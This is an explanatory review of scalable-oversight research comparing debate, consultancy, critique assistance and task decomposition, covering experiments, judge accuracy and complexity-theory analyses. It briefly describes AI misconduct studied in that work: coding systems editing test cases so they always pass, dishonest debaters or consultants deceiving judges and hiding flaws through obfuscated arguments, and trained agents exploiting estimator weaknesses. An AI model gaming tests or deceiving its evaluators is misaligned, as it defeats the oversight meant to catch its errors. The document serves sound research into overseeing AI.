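# Comparing Critique Assistance and Task Decomposition with Debate and Consultancy as Ways to Oversee AI

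## The four protocols and the comparison that is missing

Scalable oversight is the problem of evaluating AI outputs that are too hard or too long for the evaluator to check unaided. It matters because AI training relies heavily on evaluations of a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one that reads well, training rewards answers that read well, whether or not they are correct. Researchers have proposed several ways to help evaluators, most of which use other AI models to help with the checking. Debate, critique assistance and task decomposition are among the best known. Consultancy is mainly used as a baseline for measuring debate.

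To illustrate the problem, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The finished paper may look sound even though the agent computed hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and wrote up the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the result would have a hard time noticing. They also point out that when a coding system's training environment has a small flaw, the system often edits the test cases so that they always pass instead of solving the problem. Outputs also keep getting longer, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, argue that the human at the end of the process is becoming its weakest part.

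In this literature, a protocol is a fixed procedure that specifies who produces what, what the judge sees and what the judge returns. The judge gives the final verdict and is either a person or, in many experiments, a weaker model standing in for a person.

### One buggy program under each protocol

Suppose a hotel asks an AI model for a short program that reads the bookings for one room and reports whether any two of them clash. The hotel allows a new guest to arrive on the day the previous guest leaves. The model's program sorts the bookings by arrival date, compares each booking with the next one, and reports a clash if the later guest arrives on or before the day the earlier guest leaves. "On or before" is a bug, because it counts a same-day changeover as a clash. The judge, who can read a little code but has not noticed the bug, must decide whether the program is correct. In direct answering,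 the judge reads the program without help and returns "correct" or "incorrect". This is the baseline that any form of help should beat.

In debate, two strong models argue before the judge, usually for opposing answers. One argues that the program is correct and the other that it is not. The second would presumably produce a test case: one guest leaves on Friday, another arrives on Friday, and the program reports a clash. The first might reply that the sorting works and that the program compares every neighbouring pair, which is true and beside the point. After some rounds the judge decides which debater is right, and that decision is the verdict. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, in the hope that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. As Li and colleagues describe the idea, each debater can keep zooming in on a flaw in the other's case until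 what remains is simple enough for the judge to check directly. (That makes debate a relative of decomposition, and complexity theory gives the kinship an exact form.)

In consultancy, one strong model argues for one answer, and in some versions the judge may question it. The judge gives the same kind of verdict as in debate but has to find the weak spot alone. If the consultant argues that the program is correct, it has no reason to bring up Friday, so the judge has to think of it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline meant to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a person who cannot check the answer faces a single expert who may be lying.

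In critique assistance, the judge sees the candidate answer together with model-written comments on its flaws. One comment might point out that the program treats a same-day changeover as a clash. Another might claim, perhaps falsely, that the program crashes when there are no bookings. No model argues for the program, so the judge has to sort the real flaws from the invented ones alone. The judge then returns a verdict, a rating or a list of flaws, depending on the study. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier trials, which found that model-written critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and code, but also that critics make problems up.

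Task decomposition, also called factored cognition, splits a hard question or check into smaller parts that somebody judges separately and then combines. For the hotel's program the parts might be these:

- Does the sort put the bookings in order of arrival?
- Does the loop reach every neighbouring pair?
- Is it enough to compare neighbours?
- Does the comparison respect the changeover rule?

The program is correct only if all four answers are yes. A judge who reaches the last question will probably find the bug, because the question points to it. Without that question, the program would have passed. Some parts can also be hard to judge. Comparing neighbours is enough here, but seeing why takes some thought. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states the general condition that splitting is worthwhile as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and whether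 that holds for the research tasks that matter most to alignment is an open question.

Versions of task decomposition differ a good deal in who splits the question and who combines the answers. In the version that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a model splits the question, answers every part and gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. A person then answers the parts where the model's confidence was below 0.8 and may override the model's other answers. Finally, the model combines all the answers into one, so the person never judges the whole question. In the later version by Shi and colleagues, the person reviews the combined answer at the end.

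### How experimenters test debate and consultancy

The protocols are meant for questions nobody can check, but experimenters can only score questions that somebody can. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual solution, called sandwiching, in which a judge who knows less than an expert uses the protocol and the experimenter measures how close the verdicts come to expert level. The experimenter picks questions with a known correct label (the ground truth), hides the label from the judge, and arranges some gap between the judge and the models. The gap can be in information, as when the judge may not read the story that the question is about, or in ability, as when a small model judges a large one. The score is usually judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth.

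The meaning of the judge's score also depends heavily on who chooses the answer a model defends. In assigned roles, the experimenter chooses, and a consultant typically gets the wrong answer half the time. In open roles, the model chooses. A judge who always believes the consultant would score 50% with assigned roles, the same as flipping a coin, but would match the consultant's own accuracy with open roles. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the model chose the correct answer on 84% of the questions that came without a source text or images, so this judge would have scored 84% on them.

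*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) extends this criticism to judge accuracy in general. Current models are already fairly truthful, so simply deferring to them would score higher on accuracy than any protocol that relies on a weak judge, even though deference provides no oversight. Most experiments still report accuracy, but the paper proposes using the agent score difference, which is how much more the judge rewards a model for arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

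Michael and colleagues ran the first experiment in which debate clearly helped. They hired people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to argue over reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which software marked as genuine. Each question had two possible answers. In consultancy, a single expert defended one of them, picked at random, with twice a debater's word limit so that the judge got as much text per round as in debate.

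Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. About half of the judges' errors in consultancy involved evidence that a dishonest consultant withheld.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges scoring 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). The result with human experts therefore supports debate specifically against skilled deceivers. Even there the evidence is fairly weak, because the team added the consultancy condition in June 2023, months after it began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that period.

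Kenton and colleagues replaced the people with models and widened the range of tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the judge could not see a source article that the debaters could, as in the earlier experiment. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so any gap between them was in ability.

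Debate beat assigned consultancy across the tasks but did much less well against direct answering. Debate usually helped when the judge could not see the article, but giving the judge the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, debate gave one judge a significant gain (GPT-3.5, p = 0.037), gave another none, and made the weakest and strongest judges worse. The authors call consultancy a weak baseline because a coin flip decides which side the consultant takes.

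Kenton and colleagues' open-role results may be more useful for training. In open consultancy, the judge was about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When a second debater automatically took the other side, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices and lost a little accuracy on the right ones. For this comparison, the researchers reused the assigned sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen.

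The most recent evidence from human judges is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). Across five experiments, 507 people judged pairs of statements about little-known technologies, such as civilian supersonic flight or mirror-image molecules. Each person first chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the two conditions most relevant here, the person then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again.

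| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |

Debate made judges more accurate (p = 0.028) and more confident, while consultancy raised only their confidence, and by more than debate did. After a debate, 21% of judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4% switched the other way. After a consultancy, about equal numbers switched in each direction.

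The design explains part of this result. If a consultant must defend the false statement half the time and is equally persuasive on either side, average accuracy will stay the same while everyone grows more confident. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. The improvement within the debate group is better supported than the final gap of about nine points between the groups, which chance could easily produce with 92 people in one and 80 in the other.

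Model judges behaved differently. On the same material, and without any beliefs planted in them beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Claude Sonnet 4 fell by about as much after consultancies. These differences are a reason for caution about every experiment that uses a model in place of a human judge.

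### What the experiments leave out

Kenton and colleagues tested six protocols: consultancy, open consultancy, debate, open debate, direct answering without the article and direct answering with it. They did not test critique assistance or task decomposition. The paper mentions self-critique in its survey of earlier proposals, and iterated amplification, a training scheme built on decomposition, among its ideas for future work. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tested a condition in which the judge received critiques alone or a question broken into parts. The studies that did most to establish debate's reputation therefore compared it with a lone advocate and, sometimes, with no help. They do not show whether a judge would have done just as well with a list of comments.

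Labels make the gap harder to see, because a reader who relies on them alone could easily misclassify an experiment. In proposer-critic debate, one model proposes and defends an answer, and a second model agrees or disagrees with it before the judge rules. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses "debate" for a setup whose simplest form is one model's solution to a mathematics problem followed by another model's critique. The judge in that setup reads just what a judge with critique assistance reads. The difference is in the critic's incentive, since its reward grows with every judge vote against the solution.

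As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run all four protocols on the same questions with the same judges and scoring. Several studies make part of this comparison. For example, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a procedure in which the two models look for the exact point they disagree on and may concede it.

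| Study | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Critique alone | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | models | yes | yes | no | no |
| Carro and colleagues | people and models | yes | yes | no | no |
| Elasky and colleagues | models | yes, proposer-critic | yes, open | nearly | no |
| Xu and colleagues | people | no | no | no | yes |
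| Shi and colleagues | people | no | no | no | yes |

Elasky and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison. The "nearly" in their row refers to a shortened debate in which the judge sees only the proposed answer and the critic's opening statement. This is effectively critique assistance, except that the critic may also endorse the answer. However, all their judges are models, and they don't test task decomposition. They don't try to fully reconcile their results with earlier ones because, they write, differences in protocol, task and judge "make a direct comparison difficult".

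The two studies that test decomposition with people compare it with unaided judgement and with a display of the model's top few answers, but not with debate, consultancy or critique assistance. An unaided judge also appears in studies of those protocols, but gains over that judge are not directly comparable across the two groups because the questions differ. Every question in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments has two options, so a guess is right half the time. Xu and colleagues mix multiple-choice questions with free-text ones, where a guess is almost never right.

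## How critique, decomposition and debate relate in theory

Theorists have compared critique, decomposition and debate by treating them as three ways of checking a tree of sub-claims. The original claim is at the top. Below each claim are the smaller claims that together establish it, down to leaves simple enough for a person to judge.

Full task decomposition splits a question into a tree of subquestions, judges every leaf, and combines the verdicts on the way back up. Debate reaches only one leaf, because at each level the opponent disputes one part and the defender splits only that part further. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argue that this single path is evidence about the whole tree, because an opponent who could have won on another branch would have chosen it. They compare this to Go, where one game between two strong players is evidence about which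 opening move was better.

A critique covers only the top of such a path, with an answer and one objection before the verdict. The comment about same-day changeovers in the hotel's program could also be the opponent's first move in a debate. The two protocols differ at the next step, when a debate lets the defender answer a false objection, for instance by pointing to the line that handles an empty list of bookings.

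Debate is related to decomposition partly because Irving and his co-authors came up with it while trying to understand iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, a model answers them, the person combines the answers, and the model then trains on the result. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also treats factored cognition as closely related to debate, since both end in a piece of work that a person can manage.

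Amplification and debate differ in who has to work out where to look. In amplification, a person (or a model trained to imitate one) writes the sub-questions, and so has to think of asking about the changeover rule. In debate, that task falls to an opponent trying to win. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday destination. If the judge can compare any two places, a debate needs two moves: one side names a place, and the other names a better one if there is one. A decomposition built from pairwise comparisons needs about ten levels for a thousand places. They add that debate loses this advantage if amplification also trains its questioner to expose flaws in the answers.

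### What each extra move adds

Irving and colleagues represent the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They give the models unlimited computing power, then work out how much the judge can check with each kind of help. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses the same analogy to compare how much a judge can check with critiques and with several training methods.

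| Moves before the verdict | What the judge can settle | Class | Analogue in Irving and colleagues | Analogue in Saunders and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Questions the judge can answer alone | P | supervised learning | imitating human demonstrations |
| 1 | Is there an x that passes the judge's check? | NP | reinforcement learning | training on human evaluations |
| 2 | Is there an x that passes whatever y the opponent brings? | Σ₂P | two-round games | two-step debate, two-step recursive reward modelling |
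| n | The same with n alternating moves | ΣₙP | n-round games | n-step versions of both |
| Grows polynomially with the question | Any question solvable in polynomial memory | PSPACE | games of variable length | full debate |

P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that such an algorithm can check. For example, it may be very hard to find a seating plan that satisfies a long list of guests' demands, but it is easy to check one. (Saunders and colleagues write NP/co-NP, where co-NP contains the questions with short proofs of "no".) Σ₂P extends NP to questions of the form "is there an answer to which no valid objection exists?", and Π₂P covers those of the form "is there a valid objection to every answer?" These classes are the first levels of the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains everything solvable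 with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long the computation takes, including perfect play in any game with a polynomial number of moves.

Critique sits at level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy. Saunders and colleagues describe the standard hard problem for Σ₂P as essentially deciding whether an answer exists that has no recognisable critique, so the person only has to recognise a good critique when shown one. To reach level 3, they would train a model to critique critiques and have people judge those. Recursive reward modelling, in which people evaluate an answer with help from a model that was itself trained on human evaluations, moves up the same levels. Neither paper assigns consultancy a level, but a lone advocate who offers evidence looks most like level 1.

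Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. Amplification should be able to solve the same problems, because PSPACE can be defined either by adversarial games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or by recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows why the number of moves can matter. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 primes below one million, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts must be false too. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Full decomposition would require checking a million numbers.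 A critique of Alice's total alone would be close to useless, because "the real total is 78,499" gives the judge nothing to check.

This is an analogy, and it leaves out most of what could go wrong with real judges. It also assumes that each class is larger than the one below, which is widely believed but unproved. Nor does a higher level guarantee better results from actual models. Saunders and colleagues tried a simple two-step debate on pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading. One method picked the honest summary by asking a model how likely each was to contain a flaw. The other generated several critiques of each summary and asked a model how good the best one was. The direct method, which is one level down, did better however many critiques the other generated. This is only weak evidence against two-step debate in general, because the critique-scoring model may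 have scored nit-picking above serious objections.

### A tree with 64 leaves

Some numbers make the difference in cost clearer. Suppose a claim splits into 4 parts, each of those into 4, and each of those into 4 again, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 leaves. The example needs a number of assumptions:

- The claim is true only if all 64 leaves are true, and everybody agrees that the split is valid.
- A false claim has exactly one false leaf.
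- Judges get any given leaf wrong 5% of the time, whether it is true or false. Their errors are independent, and no debater can predict them.
- Nobody makes a mistake in combining verdicts or in following a debate from one level to the next.
- When the claim is false, the honest debater always finds the part that contains the false leaf.
- Only leaf judgments cost anything. Reading arguments is free.

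If one judge checks every leaf, the probability that all 64 verdicts are right is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.04. Asking three judges about each leaf and taking the majority cuts the error per leaf from 5% to about 0.7%. The probability that all 64 majority verdicts are right is then about 0.63, but this takes 192 judgments. In a debate, the judge rules on one leaf and is right 95% of the time.

| Method | Leaf judgments | Accepts a true claim | Rejects a false claim |
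|---|---|---|---|
| Check every leaf once | 64 | 4% | 99.8% |
| Majority of three on every leaf | 192 | 63% | 99.5% |
| Debate | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| Debate, majority of three on the last leaf | 3 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Checking every leaf once fails in one direction only. It almost never lets a false claim through, because the judge would have to miss the false leaf and make no mistake on the other 63. But it also throws out nearly every true claim, since one wrong verdict anywhere is enough to sink it. A check that rejects almost everything is safe but not much use. To match debate's 95% on true claims, exhaustive checking needs seven judges per leaf, or 448 judgments. (Five per leaf gets to 93%.)

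Debate's large advantage here depends on several assumptions. One is that the judge makes no mistakes in following the debate down to a single point, though a real judge can misunderstand an argument along the way. Another is that the judge will accept one refuted point as decisive. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered, and that a judge may still believe a case if its most convincing point wasn't refuted. The two most important assumptions are that nobody can predict the judge's errors and that the honest side can find the flaw.

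### When the judge's errors are predictable

Suppose the judge's errors are systematic rather than random. Each leaf has a 5% chance of being one that this judge always gets wrong, perhaps because of a common misconception, and the debaters know which leaves those are. A dishonest opponent can then defeat a true claim by steering the debate to just one such leaf. A tree of 64 leaves contains at least one 96% of the time, so debate would accept a true claim only 4% of the time, the same rate as the exhaustive check. More judges would not help if they share the misconception.

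Real judges are presumably somewhere in between. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats the judge as limited but free of error, and they worry about belief bias, people's tendency to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. They also suggest giving more weight to people who judge well, or restricting debate to the kinds of question that people judge well.

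Errors may do even more damage in training, where the debaters learn from each verdict. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops the usual assumption that the debaters know in advance how the judge will rule. Its debaters face a series of questions, never see the true answers, and must work out the judge's standards from the verdicts. For any constant d greater than 1, the paper constructs problems in which the best deterministic learner makes only d mistakes in total if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels lead to roughly k mistakes plus some smaller terms. So if d is 10, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the model wrong something like 10% of the time, however long training goes on. These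 are worst cases, and real tasks may be less severe, but a judge's accuracy in a one-off experiment may overstate how well a model trained on that judge's verdicts would do.

Lechner and colleagues also found cases where two opposed debaters can't learn the right answers at all, but two cooperating debaters can learn them after a constant number of mistakes. This complicates the usual explanation that debate works because the debaters compete.

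### Obfuscated arguments

Since 2018, theorists have mostly worked on the other assumption, that the honest debater always finds the false part. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem now called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard pieces, so that both sides know there is a flaw but neither can say where.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate obfuscated arguments with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick procedure, the Miller-Rabin test, shows that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and says that each interval contains no factor. Bob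 has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to find a factor to show which one. Whichever interval he picks, Alice divides it again, and he will almost certainly end at an interval that contains no factor, as she said.

Here Bob can respond by running the Miller-Rabin test in front of the judge, if the rules let him bring his own evidence. The real difficulty is arguments that have no such shortcut. Obfuscation is also not only a theoretical problem, since according to Brown-Cohen and co-authors it arose unprompted in Barnes's earlier empirical work.

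Obfuscation hurts critique and debate because both the critic and the debater need to locate the flaw. In the tree of 64 leaves, a debater who can only guess will reach the false leaf one time in 64. Exhaustive decomposition doesn't need anyone to locate the flaw first, because the judge checks every leaf, but that becomes impossible once the tree is large.

One response is to make the defender write everything down. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who may use exponentially many. However, according to the 2025 paper, the debaters must produce the full argument in a form that people could judge. For a large software change, that would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer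 any plausible criticism in advance.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol tries to keep the short path and still cope with flaws that nobody can find. Bob no longer has to point at the false part. He only has to give sensible probabilities:

1. Alice (the prover) answers the question, and Bob (the estimator) gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
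3. Alice chooses the sub-claim where she thinks Bob's number is furthest off and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim. At each level, Alice earns a reward if she has correctly predicted the direction of an inconsistency between Bob's earlier number and his new ones.
5. At the bottom, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. The rewards grow from level to level, so being caught late costs Bob more than he can have gained by lying early.

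Suppose Alice has hidden one false leaf in the tree of 64 leaves, and neither she nor Bob knows where it is. Bob can give each of the four top parts a one-in-four chance of containing it. Alice has to pick a part, most likely a true one, and Bob's estimate for that part is off by only a quarter. His error falls to a sixteenth one level down and to a sixty-fourth at the leaf. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little from hiding a flaw that she can't locate either.

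Under the main theorem, an honest prover does well if she can split the claim into parts she can answer and the split is stable. A dishonest prover loses on average to an estimator who uses more computation than she does, even if her split is unstable and her sub-claims are obfuscated. The estimator's extra computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts per split. That factor is about 4,000 for four parts and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when each split has few parts.

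A split is stable if small errors in the parts make only a small difference to the combined answer. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability with conditional probabilities instead of each part's unconditional probability of being wrong.

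Under this requirement, the protocol rejects Alice's argument if she can find only an unstable way to split it. This happens even when the argument is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish correct arguments of that kind from incorrect ones. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, since a single bad step invalidates the whole proof. The paper suggests asking for machine-checkable proofs of mathematical sub-claims and using prover-estimator debate only for fuzzier ones.

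So far the attempt to train models this way has gone badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator, on questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Results from a one-billion-parameter model are weak evidence for that claim about scale, especially as the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even before training. They also trained the estimator directly on correct labels for the sub-claims, whereas the theory uses human judgment only at the bottom of the decomposition. The experiment is better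 evidence that the protocol is hard to set up than that its incentives are wrong.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and states which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and the debate continues on that part. Bob needs to know how the parts affect the conclusion, but not which part is false.

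The odds depend on fractional block sensitivity, which is the same as stability. Each part gets a weight, chosen so that every set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If Bob picks a part with probability proportional to its weight in that smallest sum, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

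Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that a majority is enough. Overturning her result takes 17 errors among the 66, so each of those papers needs a weight of only 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, a little under 4. If she had claimed 50 of 99, a single error would overturn the result and ρ would be 50. Bob catches a lie over d levels with probability at least 1 in ρᵈ. With three levels of 99 papers each, and two thirds in favour at each level, the tree has 970,299 leaves and his chance is at least 1 in 64. He can repeat the debate until the chance of missing the lie is small.

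The worked example with 64 leaves does much worse. Its conclusion holds only if every part holds, so each part must have a weight of 1 and ρ is 4 at each level. Over three levels that multiplies to 4³ = 64, the number of leaves. Bob would need about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching one false leaf, which is more work than checking all 64.

No other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Li and colleagues prove that a checker that can ask for human judgment on only one leaf at a time needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ questions to be right with probability 1 − ε, even if Bob is honest and the full tree is visible. For 95% reliability on the 64 leaves, the minimum is 58 questions. The same tree needed one judgment when the honest debater knew where the flaw was, so nearly all of debate's apparent saving in that example came from Bob's knowledge.

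The October protocol has stronger guarantees than its predecessor, prover-estimator debate. Prover-estimator debate works on average over a range of questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. In the October protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. The authors expect this to make training more stable, but they present the protocol as theory and have not trained any models with it.

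### Why shallow tasks should hardly separate critique from debate

Anyone designing an experiment most needs to know when the extra rounds of a debate should make a difference. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) comes close to answering this, though its subject is how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Its main tool is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of her computation, Bob points to one step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. For any question that debate can efficiently decide, the judge then needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

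Cross-examination is effectively a critique, with one full answer, one objection and one verdict. In the example with 64 leaves, the general bound for this method is nine bits: six to locate the alleged error, one for Alice's result at that point and two for the inputs it came from. In the paper's other method, the two sides move down the tree one fork at a time, as in an ordinary debate, which takes at most seven bits. Both figures assume that the judge reads every bit correctly. With the earlier 5% error rate, a critic who could see all 64 leaves and name the false one would lead the judge to the right verdict 95% of the time, just as a debater would.

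Critique and debate should therefore score about the same on shallow tasks, where a model can write out its whole case and the judge can check a specific objection directly. Judging the hotel's program is such a task. Once somebody produces the Friday test case, nothing the defender adds should change the verdict. A reply can help only if the objection is doubtful and the judge can't check it. The model-judge experiments in which rebuttals add little fit this prediction.

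If debate beats critique on a shallow task, depth is unlikely to be the reason, and the experimenter should look for another difference, such as the critic's incentives or how much text the judge saw. A tie on a shallow task is very weak evidence about deep tasks like the prime count, where a single objection gives the judge nothing to check. An experiment meant to distinguish the two protocols needs questions where the judge can hear a correct objection and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

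## Human trials of critique assistance on its own

Human trials of critique assistance have mostly used shallow tasks, such as summaries of a few pages, short programs and exam questions. A person can usually check a specific objection to one of these within minutes, so these tasks are close to the best case for critiques. Most of the trials measured how many flaws people found, and critiques often increased that number. The few that measured whether people reached the right verdict found small gains or none.

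### Flaws in summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first of these experiments. Contract workers read summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed as many different flaws as they could find. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Some workers had no help, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. The summaries came from the same model, from people trying to write good summaries, and from people who deliberately hid a flaw in theirs.

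Workers with critiques found about 50% more flaws than workers without them and spent about as long on each summary. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws they found also rose. Workers found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries with critiques, up from 54% without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. In an earlier run, workers found 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

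Most of the flaws that assisted workers reported came straight from the model, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. They may have been accepting complaints just because they sounded right. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries, who had recorded the flaws they planted, to look for those flaws in the other workers' lists and judge whether the remaining complaints were valid.

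| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of complaints judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Critiques therefore helped people find real flaws. The percentages in the first row each have a standard error of 5 points, so the difference between them is about two and a half standard errors. But the figures also imply that invalid complaints rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because their share stayed roughly constant while the total grew.

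The control also covers only flawed summaries, so it can't show how often critiques lead people to reject a sound one, an error a judge also has to avoid. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

### Bugs in code, real and invented

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critique assistance on code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code. To get training data, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could much more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded good.

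In the trial, contractors reviewed programs from scratch or started from a CriticGPT critique, which they could edit, cut or add to. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. Other contractors then compared the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people 63% of the time, and preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT 60% of the time. On planted bugs, which were harder for people to spot, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Adding a person to CriticGPT did not make the critiques more complete. The person mainly helped by removing false claims, so the teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone, though still more than unaided people.

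CriticGPT's main weakness was inventing bugs. One program was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT correctly objected that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, but it then overstated two other problems. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims generally caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. They could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would give the best training labels.

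People can correct for invented bugs only if they recognise them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They detected 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Checking these ratings is different from reviewing code, but the result suggests that even experts miss many of an AI's mistakes.

CriticGPT also flagged problems in ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had called flawless. When a second contractor reviewed the flagged answers with the critiques, they agreed in 24% of cases that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is imperfect because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had found a problem, while the 6% comes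 from a separate check without that filter.

### When comments narrow the search

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, got a much less encouraging result, and they counted planted problems instead of asking raters which review they preferred. 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a review that listed every planted problem. The developers believed the complete review was also generated automatically.

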